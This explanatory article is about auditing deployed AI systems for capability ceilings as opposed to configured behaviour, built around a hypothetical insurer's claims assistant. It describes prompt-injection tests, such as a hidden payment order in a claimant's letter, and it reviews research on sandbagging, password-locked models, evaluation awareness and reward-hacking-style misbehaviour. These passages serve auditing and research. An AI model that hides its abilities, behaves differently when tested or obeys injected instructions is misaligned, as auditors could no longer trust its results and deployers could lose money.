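# Auditing deployed AI systems for capability ceilings rather than configured behaviour

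## What sits between a model and its users in a company

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use such models to read contracts, answer customers, write software and handle paperwork. Employees almost never use the model on its own. The tools they open also include instructions they cannot see, a limit on how long the model may work, software that lets it search files or operate other programs, filters, and the supplier's arrangements for running it. All of these affect the output, so observing the system at work gives good information about the system as a whole but sometimes very little about the model inside it.

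Auditors need to distinguish what a system does from what it could do. *Configured behaviour* is what a deployed system does under its present settings, instructions, permissions and safeguards. The *capability ceiling* is the best performance obtainable from a model on a kind of task within stated limits of money, time, access and skill. The definition includes these limits because a funded team with a month will get more out of a model than one analyst with an afternoon. The *deployment ceiling* is the most a deployed system could do with the tools, data and permissions it can reach. A more capable model does not always give a system a higher deployment ceiling. For example, a mediocre model with an administrator's password can delete a database, so it can do more damage than a brilliant model that can only read one folder.

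At a hypothetical insurer, claims handlers use an assistant built on a commercial model that the insurer rents through a cloud provider. Someone in the claims department wrote instructions telling the assistant to summarise claims for the handler and never approve payments. It has followed them for a year. The assistant fetches files using a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. The IT department reused this account from an older program, and it can also write to the payments system.

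### The layers, from the weights outwards

The bottom layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the weights do not support a skill, no setting in a higher layer can add it, though a tool may do the job instead. Within that limit, the same model can behave very differently in different products. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a 2026 analysis of how its business customers use AI, describes the chat assistant ChatGPT and the agent Codex as running on the same underlying models. Codex can edit files and carry out multi-step tasks because OpenAI has given it tools for working on a computer.

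Post-training comes next. After its first round of training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant, which lets ordinary users get more from it, and to decline certain requests, which limits what they can get. Post-training is not strictly a separate layer, because it changes the same numerical weights as the first round. It still merits separate treatment because a refusal is poor evidence of inability. For that reason, developers also test a *helpful-only version*, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals can also distort tests of harmless tasks. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to read transcripts, partly because subtle refusals do not show up in an average score.

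The system prompt is text that the company, or the vendor of the tool, places ahead of every conversation. It is the easiest layer to change, but its side effects are hard to predict, and even an instruction about style can lower test results. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, more concise by adding a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained of worse results, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a small drop of 3% on two different models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

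Settings also control how much work the model may do. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a *reasoning effort* setting governs how much. The *token budget* is the total amount of text that a model may read and write while working on a task. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from `low` to `max`. At lower effort, a model reasons more briefly and makes fewer, terser tool calls. On long agent prompts at `low`, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. For the larger Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends keeping `max` for rare tasks and for measuring the model's ceiling, so the supplier itself treats the default as below the ceiling. Anthropic also warns that the gain from `max` over the level below is often small. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on output, and reasoning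 counts towards it, so a company that sets the limit low to save money can cut off an answer that the model was about to give.

The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on the same tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands. The causes were often mundane. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, so 34 of its runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions, and it ended 48 Kimi K3 runs because the model kept sending an edit command without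 its required content.

Most scaffold differences are probably smaller than that. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds and, unlike most earlier studies, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On their larger set of software-repair tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed about as many individual outcomes as rerunning the same setup. But one model scored 8 to 9 points lower in the scaffold OpenCode, where its replies were also cut off at the output limit, and another scored 14 points higher there than in a rival scaffold. The 27-point gap for Claude Opus 5 comes from single scored runs, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be luck. The likeliest reading of the two studies is that competent scaffolds mostly give similar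 scores unless a model runs into a particular defect, and nobody can tell which pairings will have this problem without running them.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends judging an underlying model by testing it in several scaffolds, which gives evidence about its capability ceiling. An auditor who wants to judge a deployed system can instead treat its scaffold as part of what is being tested.

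Permissions and data access decide which files, records and networks the assistant can reach, and under whose identity. They can change results even when the model's skill stays the same. In early runs by Liu and Han, the models had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model fetched the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the network connection. An auditor who had seen only the scores would have attributed them to programming skill.

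A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks or redirects certain requests. One kind is trained refusal. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens what users send or what the main model writes. A classifier can block an answer that the main model could and would have given, and the user may see only an apology that looks like a refusal. Some services handle a flagged request with a *fallback* to another, usually weaker, model, so the user ends up judging the wrong model.

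The last of these is the *serving configuration*, or how a provider runs a model, including the version, numerical precision, context length (how much text the model can take in at once), routing and default settings. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, citing context length and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time). Routing can also change which model receives an input. Li and colleagues had set every model to run on its own maker's servers, but in four tasks the provider's standard arrangement sent images meant for DeepSeek V4 Pro to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

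### What the claims assistant does not do

After a year of use, nearly everything the insurer's staff firmly believe their assistant can't do has a cause other than the limits of the model's abilities.

| What the assistant does not do | Layer that accounts for it | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell from a scan whether a signature is forged | Trained weights, perhaps | A different model |
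| Write a realistic fake repair invoice for a fraud-awareness course | Post-training (refusal) | A fuller explanation of the purpose |
| Approve a payment | System prompt | An edited prompt, or text that overrides it |
| Notice that two statements 200 pages apart conflict | Reasoning effort and token budget | A higher setting |
| Compare a repair quote with current prices | Tools (no web search) | One more tool |
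| Connect a claim with the customer's claims from earlier years | Data access (no archive) | Read access to the archive |
| Summarise a claim about a spill at a pesticide plant | Safeguard classifier | An exemption from the supplier |
| Describe small details in photographs of damage | Routing (images go to a smaller model) | A different route |

Only the forged signature may reflect a real limit of the model. Even that is uncertain, because examining a failure doesn't show whether better prompting or a better scan would have prevented it. The other seven would change if somebody altered a setting, a contract or a sentence.

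The payment is the worrying case because only a one-sentence instruction to the model prevents it. The connector that the insurer bought for reading claim files can also change records, the service account has permission to write payments, and nobody has to confirm a write. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security organisation's list of the main risks in applications built on language models, traces such problems to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the insurer's system has all three. OWASP's example of excessive permissions is a tool meant for reading data that connects to a database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete. The risk has risen from sixth place in the 2025 list to third in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

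OWASP recommends that the downstream system check every request against its own rules, so that nothing depends on the model's judgement of what it may do. Suppose the insurer follows this advice and removes the service account's permission to write payments. Configured behaviour doesn't change, because the assistant was already approving nothing. The capability ceiling doesn't change either, because the model is still as good at working out what a claim is worth. Only the deployment ceiling drops, which is the one that could have cost the insurer money. A sterner prompt might have made the assistant less likely to attempt a payment, but it would have left the payments system just as open.

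### Can it, does it tend to, can it be made to

A *capability test* measures the best a model can do, a *propensity test* measures how a model or system tends to behave when nobody is pushing it, and a *safeguard test* is a deliberate attempt to get past the protections. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but consistently does not do so otherwise. It points out that measuring either the system's coding skill or this tendency would not reveal the other. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates general safeguard tests, such as a search for a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats every protection at once), from tests of the protections in one field, such as biology.

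To test capability on the insurer's payments, auditors would tell the assistant to approve a claim in a copy of the payments system, give it every help, and check whether it produced a valid payment. To test propensity, they would leave its instructions unchanged, run a thousand ordinary claims, some with angry letters about overdue money, and count its attempts to pay. To test safeguards, they would hide an order to pay in a claimant's letter and see whether the assistant obeyed. Zero attempts in the propensity test would not show whether the assistant could make a payment or whether it would obey a hidden order. The result might not even show how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The International Network notes that behaviour may change when the input contains cues that suggest a test, and that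 a model may be aware of the test without saying so.

Capability tests depend on *elicitation*, the work done after training to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools, several attempts from which the tester picks the best, an agent scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured performance and the best obtainable. Tuning prompts on the same questions used for the reported score will inflate that score, so the International Network suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions unseen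 until the end.

### Why a company should care about the difference

A company that approves an AI system based on its behaviour has approved it under particular settings, and those can change without a second risk review. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. Notices told users that they could switch back, but most kept the default. Later that month a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had at some point been idle for an hour. The product became noticeably worse, although the API that other companies use was unaffected, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. When Anthropic corrected them in April, it set the newest model's default effort above high, so a change in defaults can also raise a system's ability overnight. Settings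 can change even when the company using the model does nothing. According to Anthropic, a request that omits the effort setting runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. Popular scaffolds also ship more than two releases a day, according to a count cited by Liu and Han, mostly with changes to prompts, tools and context handling.

Users and attackers do not stay within the defaults either. The AI Security Institute expects skilled or malicious users to reach abilities that a simple query does not bring out, depending on their expertise and computing resources. Some attacks require little of either. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's email and follows instructions in an incoming message to search the inbox and forward what it finds, an attack known as prompt injection. An insurer's claims assistant could be exposed to the same attack because it routinely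 reads letters from strangers.

Suppliers also replace the model itself. According to Microsoft's *Model versions*, customers with standard deployments on its cloud can upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working once Microsoft retires the model. For OpenAI's models, customers get at least two weeks' notice of a new default and a warning that behaviour may change. Two weeks is short for an insurer whose first approval took three months. A post on Microsoft Tech Community advises companies to keep an inventory of every deployment with its model version, upgrade policy and owner. Without one, the insurer may not know which model it approved.

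The remaining reason is money. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* describes a "capability overhang", in which models can already do far more than most people and companies use them for. OpenAI sells the remedy, which is a reason for some caution, but its usage data support the claim. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 the heaviest-using tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, though both had access to the same models. In the heavy-using firms, 21% of active users used plugins, which connect the model to company data and tools, each week, compared with 9% in typical firms. OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, and a firm that produces eight times the text may not be getting more value from it. Still, the insurer's handlers spend their afternoons looking for contradictions in 300-page files, and nobody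 there has tried the assistant on that job at a higher effort setting.

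## What a test can and cannot show about a capability ceiling

Suppose one of the insurer's handlers gives the assistant a 300-page file in which she knows two witness statements conflict, and the assistant misses the conflict. The model may lack the skill, but she may also have phrased the request badly, left the effort setting too low, or hit a bad run that would not recur. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing capability from a single failed item, because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer can cause the same failure. A single success would have taught her more than this failure did, though less than she might think.

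### What it means to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an idea from the philosophy of human abilities: a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They define this more exactly by saying that a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across requests, the model succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and any filters. The model itself is only the function that its weights compute.

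Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model "tried" to do a task, in a sense that implies no wants or intentions. The output should change when somebody alters a part of the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when they alter a part that doesn't. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly. But it still answers 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding.

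This test would be useful for checking whether the insurer's assistant can spot forged signatures. Say the assistant labels 90 of 100 sample documents correctly. If most of the forgeries were poor photocopies, it may have sorted the documents by image quality. An auditor can paste a genuine signature into a bad copy and see whether the verdict changes. Harding and Sharadin cite research that found a similar problem in BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well at judging whether one statement follows from others, but largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. Its performance fell once the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. So even a success needs further checking before it counts as proof of the ability the auditor had in mind.

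To measure an ability on this account, testers run many requests under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and look for conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed. When the claims assistant declines to write a fake repair invoice for the fraud-awareness course, testers exclude the refusal, whereas an ordinary benchmark would score it as a failure. Excluding refusals leaves a smaller sample. If the assistant refuses 97 requests and writes three good invoices, it scores three out of three. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of requests.

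They hold that refusal training mostly leaves abilities in place and makes attempts rarer. They raise a possible counterexample, in which training works so well that no prompt can get the model to attempt the harmful task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. One possible repair is to say that a model has an ability only if some action leading to the result is practically available to it. For a text model, this means having a reasonable probability of writing the necessary text. Ability then diminishes gradually as that probability falls, and somebody has to choose the point below which the model no longer counts as able.

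*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs for the probability of success, one close to zero for tasks that are effectively impossible and a higher one for reliable ability. When the probability falls between them, a success may be a lucky guess. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if it takes training. These definitions will sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same model, so an auditor who writes "cannot" has to name the definition she used.

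### What the assistant can reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the whole system and its surroundings. It defines *affordances* as a system's resources and opportunities for acting on the world, such as internet access. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any imaginable affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has, and its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do after using its current position to gain more affordances. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can reach that ability if it can browse to an online calculator.

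For the claims assistant, approving a payment is a contextual capability, since only a sentence in the prompt prevents it. Comparing a repair quote with current prices is only an absolute capability, because the assistant has no web search. The assistant cannot open the archive to connect a claim with the customer's earlier claims, but its service account can access the payments system. If that system also shows past payments, the assistant could piece together much of the customer's history from them. The ability would then be reachable, although nobody in the IT department decided to grant it.

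Reachable capabilities correspond closely to the deployment ceiling. Absolute capabilities go beyond the capability ceiling, which always comes with stated limits. Nobody could test a system under every imaginable set of affordances, so auditors can reason about an absolute capability but cannot measure it.

If the supplier's classifier blocked every answer about the pesticide spill, the model would keep its general ability, but the insurer's system would lack what Harding and Sharadin call a *deployment-specific* ability. The Apollo researchers draw the same distinction and would call the ability absolute but not contextual.

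Harding and Sharadin treat a prompt as a background condition, so if some prompt brings out an ability, the model already had it. But Sharkey and colleagues count the system prompt and any attached database as parts of the system, so a new prompt can add to what the system is capable of. Their example is a system prompt that contains the documentation for hacking software. Suppose the insurer puts its claims manual in the prompt and the assistant begins to apply the policy exclusions correctly. Sharkey and colleagues' view is more useful for auditing a deployed system, because the manual is part of what the insurer approved and replacing it requires a new test. They also recommend an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances, which would have caught the reused service account.

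### Successes set a lower bound

If a model completes a task and the auditor has ruled out coincidence, the model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that the task is beyond it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a model's best performance. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might let it succeed where it had failed. A model might also learn the missing part of a skill from material in its context, so testers can't easily predict its performance on a whole task by measuring the parts separately.

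Their main example comes from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a scaffold from the later Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

That is a dramatic case from an old model. Liu and Han found much smaller gaps between most of today's scaffolds, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves think later models may rely less on this kind of help. But the 5% came from a published benchmark, and nobody could have told from the number alone that it was fourteen times too low.

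A lower bound taken from a test may understate how well a model does real work. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, it will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. Real tasks do not come from that source, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that the model may do considerably better on them.

Barnett and Thiergart say that tests' inability to set upper bounds on a model's capabilities is fundamental. They are probably right about the best that anyone could ever do with a model. But they accept a narrower upper bound for misuse, which depends on how much people can get out of the model. In principle, if testers are better at this than every likely attacker and still fail, the attackers should fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard.

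### When a failed search sets an upper bound

An auditor cannot observe next year's claimants, so she tests the system with a team at least as dangerous as they are, and limits her conclusion to people with less skill, labour and access than the team. If two professional testers have a month, a copy of the insurer's system and the full text of its prompt, and still cannot get a payment approved by writing letters, a claimant with a grievance and a free weekend probably can't either. The conclusion depends on this comparison between the testers and the claimant, which an outsider can check without knowing much about the model.

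The comparison is not valid if the attackers are better than the team, as a government's specialists might be. It also goes out of date as techniques improve and the deployment changes, though the insurer can repeat the exercise. For a model with public weights, repeating it is not enough, because no team can represent everyone who will work on that model over the following years. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using a helpful-only version or by retraining the model, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this argument relies on nobody stealing the weights.

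A skilled team may still underestimate a model that performs worse in the test than it would in deployment. The model may refuse, imitate a mediocre human, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The auditor therefore tests a version that should do at least as well as the deployed model at its most capable, usually a helpful-only version with good prompts or a copy with extra training on the task. If that version also fails, its performance is an upper bound on the deployed model's capability, provided that the auditor's methods brought out the best that version could do.

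That proviso can fail for ordinary reasons. If the insurer trained a copy on 5,000 summaries by its own handlers, the copy might learn to read a file as a handler does and miss what handlers miss, because people can only demonstrate what they can do and grade what they can judge. Narrow underperformance is more worrying. If testers use five dangerous tasks for training and another five for the test, and the model holds back on just one of the test tasks, the training may not correct the problem, and the low score will look like inability. Training may also be unable to bring out some abilities at all, such as improving at a job over a month of accumulated notes, if no training run lasts that long.

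Researchers can check such a procedure by planting a hidden ability in a model and seeing whether the procedure recovers it, but they can only plant abilities they already know how to produce. A company that rents its model can rarely do any of this because the supplier keeps the helpful-only version, so the company depends on the supplier's tests for this half of the argument.

### What repeated attempts add

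Outputs vary from run to run even when the model, prompt and task stay the same, so a system that fails a task once may succeed on another attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% success rate therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on p when all n attempts fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, n straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

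| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | 95% upper bound on the rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A hundred clean trials may feel thorough, but they are compatible with a behaviour that occurs nearly 300 times in 10,000 uses.

The repeated-attempt formula can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task also have only a 1% chance of producing a success. Repetition helps only when failures come from chance rather than missing skill, and only if somebody can recognise the success. A fraudster sees the money arrive, but a handler with 100 different valuations of the same claim does not know which one is right.

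The zero-success bound holds only for the tested combination of model version, prompt, scaffold, effort setting and task source. A thousand more runs of GPT-4 Turbo in its first scaffold would have estimated the 5% more precisely but given no indication that 71% was possible.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that repeated sampling alone can elicit harmful answers that a single attempt misses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

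A separate model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes could inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that, but some of Llama's 74% could still be judging errors.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

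Some requests are more likely than others to produce a given behaviour. If request i produces it with probability p_i, the chance of seeing it at least once across n requests is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Much of that chance often comes from the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour, and a small test set will probably not contain them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these extremes from a small test. They measure the probability for each of, say, 1,000 requests, keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten points and extend it.

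When p is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10^−5 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk to four fifths of its size. The worst in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−3.2, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−2.56, or 0.28%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, their forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This accuracy is coarse, but it is enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million one. The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test set, and attackers who learn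 from their failures will break that assumption. The experiments also stopped at deployments about a thousand times the size of the test.

Later methods need less testing. Angell and colleagues steer a model to make it unsafe, sample from the unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe one. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model being tested so that a small set of tasks accurately predicts its worst case.

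A company that rents its model cannot steer or retrain it in these ways, but it can use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which needs only prompts and responses. The method starts with a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, searches nearby for prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach a one-in-a-thousand event. With as few as 200 queries, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often a model produces enormously long answers. They tried this on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts come from random numbers rather than from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. The insurer could use the method to compare two models, but not to predict next year's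 bill.

### Testing only the system in use

A manager at the insurer might object to most of this. Claimants will meet the assistant with its present prompt, tools and filters, so the manager may see no reason to pay for tests of the model in other arrangements. The objection has considerable merit. Jones and colleagues note that a search optimised to find bad behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. A test that resembles the real work is also better evidence about that work, which is why Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to take the deployment environment into account.

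OpenAI has developed a strong version of the manager's approach. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Evaluation awareness was also close to its level in real traffic and far below its level in traditional tests.

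For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking, but found 35.2. On their main statistical score, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better where rates had changed substantially. They set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, the same bound that the zero-success formula gives for 100,000 clean conversations. They left out business and API traffic, so their rates may not apply to an insurer's claims files. They still regard traditional stress tests as crucial for rare, severe cases.

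Harding and Sharadin's notion of deployment-specific ability suggests that a test of a system "in use" should hold fixed what users cannot change and vary what they can. The manager mistakenly takes "in use" to mean "as people have used it so far". Claimants decide what goes into their letters, so the test has to include letters that a determined fraudster would write. If the insurer wants its approval to still hold after a default setting changes or a tool is added, the test has to cover those changes too.

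Whether to test for the ceiling or for typical performance depends mostly on how much a single success or failure matters. One payment approved on a hidden instruction costs the insurer money whatever the assistant does with the next 9,999 letters, so the ceiling is the right target there. The same is true when the insurer wants to know whether the assistant could take on a new job, such as finding contradictions. For routine claim summaries, typical performance at the present settings matters more because the benefits and harm build up over ordinary files. The best of ten summaries is irrelevant if the handler sees only one.

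Some work needs a model to succeed consistently, not just on average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts, which a ceiling test would count as a perfect score. When all four attempts had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%.

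Much of that drop comes from compounding. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The least consistent model succeeded at least once in over 98% of families, but all four times in only 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be startling, so these are not everyday error rates. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. If the insurer wants its assistant to count the dents in photographs of damaged cars, a higher effort setting probably won't make the counts dependable.

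## Experiments on models that hide abilities

Researchers can measure how much ability a test misses by training a model to hide an ability whose true level they know. They train the model to do a task well when a secret phrase appears in the prompt and badly when it doesn't. Testers who don't have the phrase then try to bring out the good performance by other means. If the model solves 60% of a set of problems with the phrase and 20% without it, a method that gets it to 50% without the phrase has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

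### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know how well auditors would cope if a developer hid a model's abilities, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or if a model did so itself. Researchers know of only a few natural cases to study. In one, some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

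Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability when it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it when some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count, so asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By this definition, an assistant that needs the claims manual in its prompt to apply the policy exclusions did not possess that ability beforehand. An ability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that reveals it, so an ability the developer knows about may be hidden from the auditor.

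To lock a model, the researchers trained it to give a weak model's answers to plain questions and a strong model's answers to questions with the password. For programming, the locked model had 7 billion parameters (weights). Without the password, it imitated Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of the size and far worse at writing code. The other main tasks were solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

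When the testers had good examples, they could easily unlock the models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on correct answers written without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. On code explanations, the models improved quickly but never matched their score with the password.

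The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own ceiling, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

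A model that had learned to hide its ability in several subjects usually recovered in all of them after training on one, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject in which the model was not holding back had little effect on the others. An auditor who trains a model on safe tasks, where it has no reason to underperform, should therefore not expect much improvement on tasks where it is hiding its ability.

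People can sometimes recognise a good answer even when nobody can write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested expert iteration for such cases. In each round, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. After 50 rounds, the method had recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a problem, so training rarely had a correct answer to reinforce. If a correct answer turned up once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 would have about a 6% chance of containing one.

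One objection was that fine-tuning would easily remove these locks because it had put them in place. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a very small model with a toy task, applying simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that had learned the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned it later. Real models might still be harder to unlock. The researchers had trained their models to perform well on the tasks before hiding that ability, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden ability.

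*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of locked model. One had an ordinary password lock, and the other had a lock designed to be harder to overcome, which disrupted the model's internal activity unless the password was present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting methods such as showing the model solved examples or writing the first words of its answer could recover the ability from both, but steering could not. On code generation with the tougher lock, only fine-tuning succeeded. Combining methods also helped. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

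### An audit with planted sandbaggers

In both of these studies, the testers knew that every model was hiding something. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything, and has to avoid accusing models that are simply weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) put testers in that position. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, formed two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and the blue team had to work out which ones, and on which tests.

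A referee enforced the rules. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password, which proved it had the ability. The benign models could not score more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from, but the red team could still give any model odd behaviours that did not affect its scores. To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90% confidence of sandbagging to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every benign model, with evidence the referee could follow.

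In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team spent 40 person-hours and caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then another 80 in which it could. It received no feedback on its performance between these two stages. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, capture-the-flag security puzzles, and noughts and crosses.

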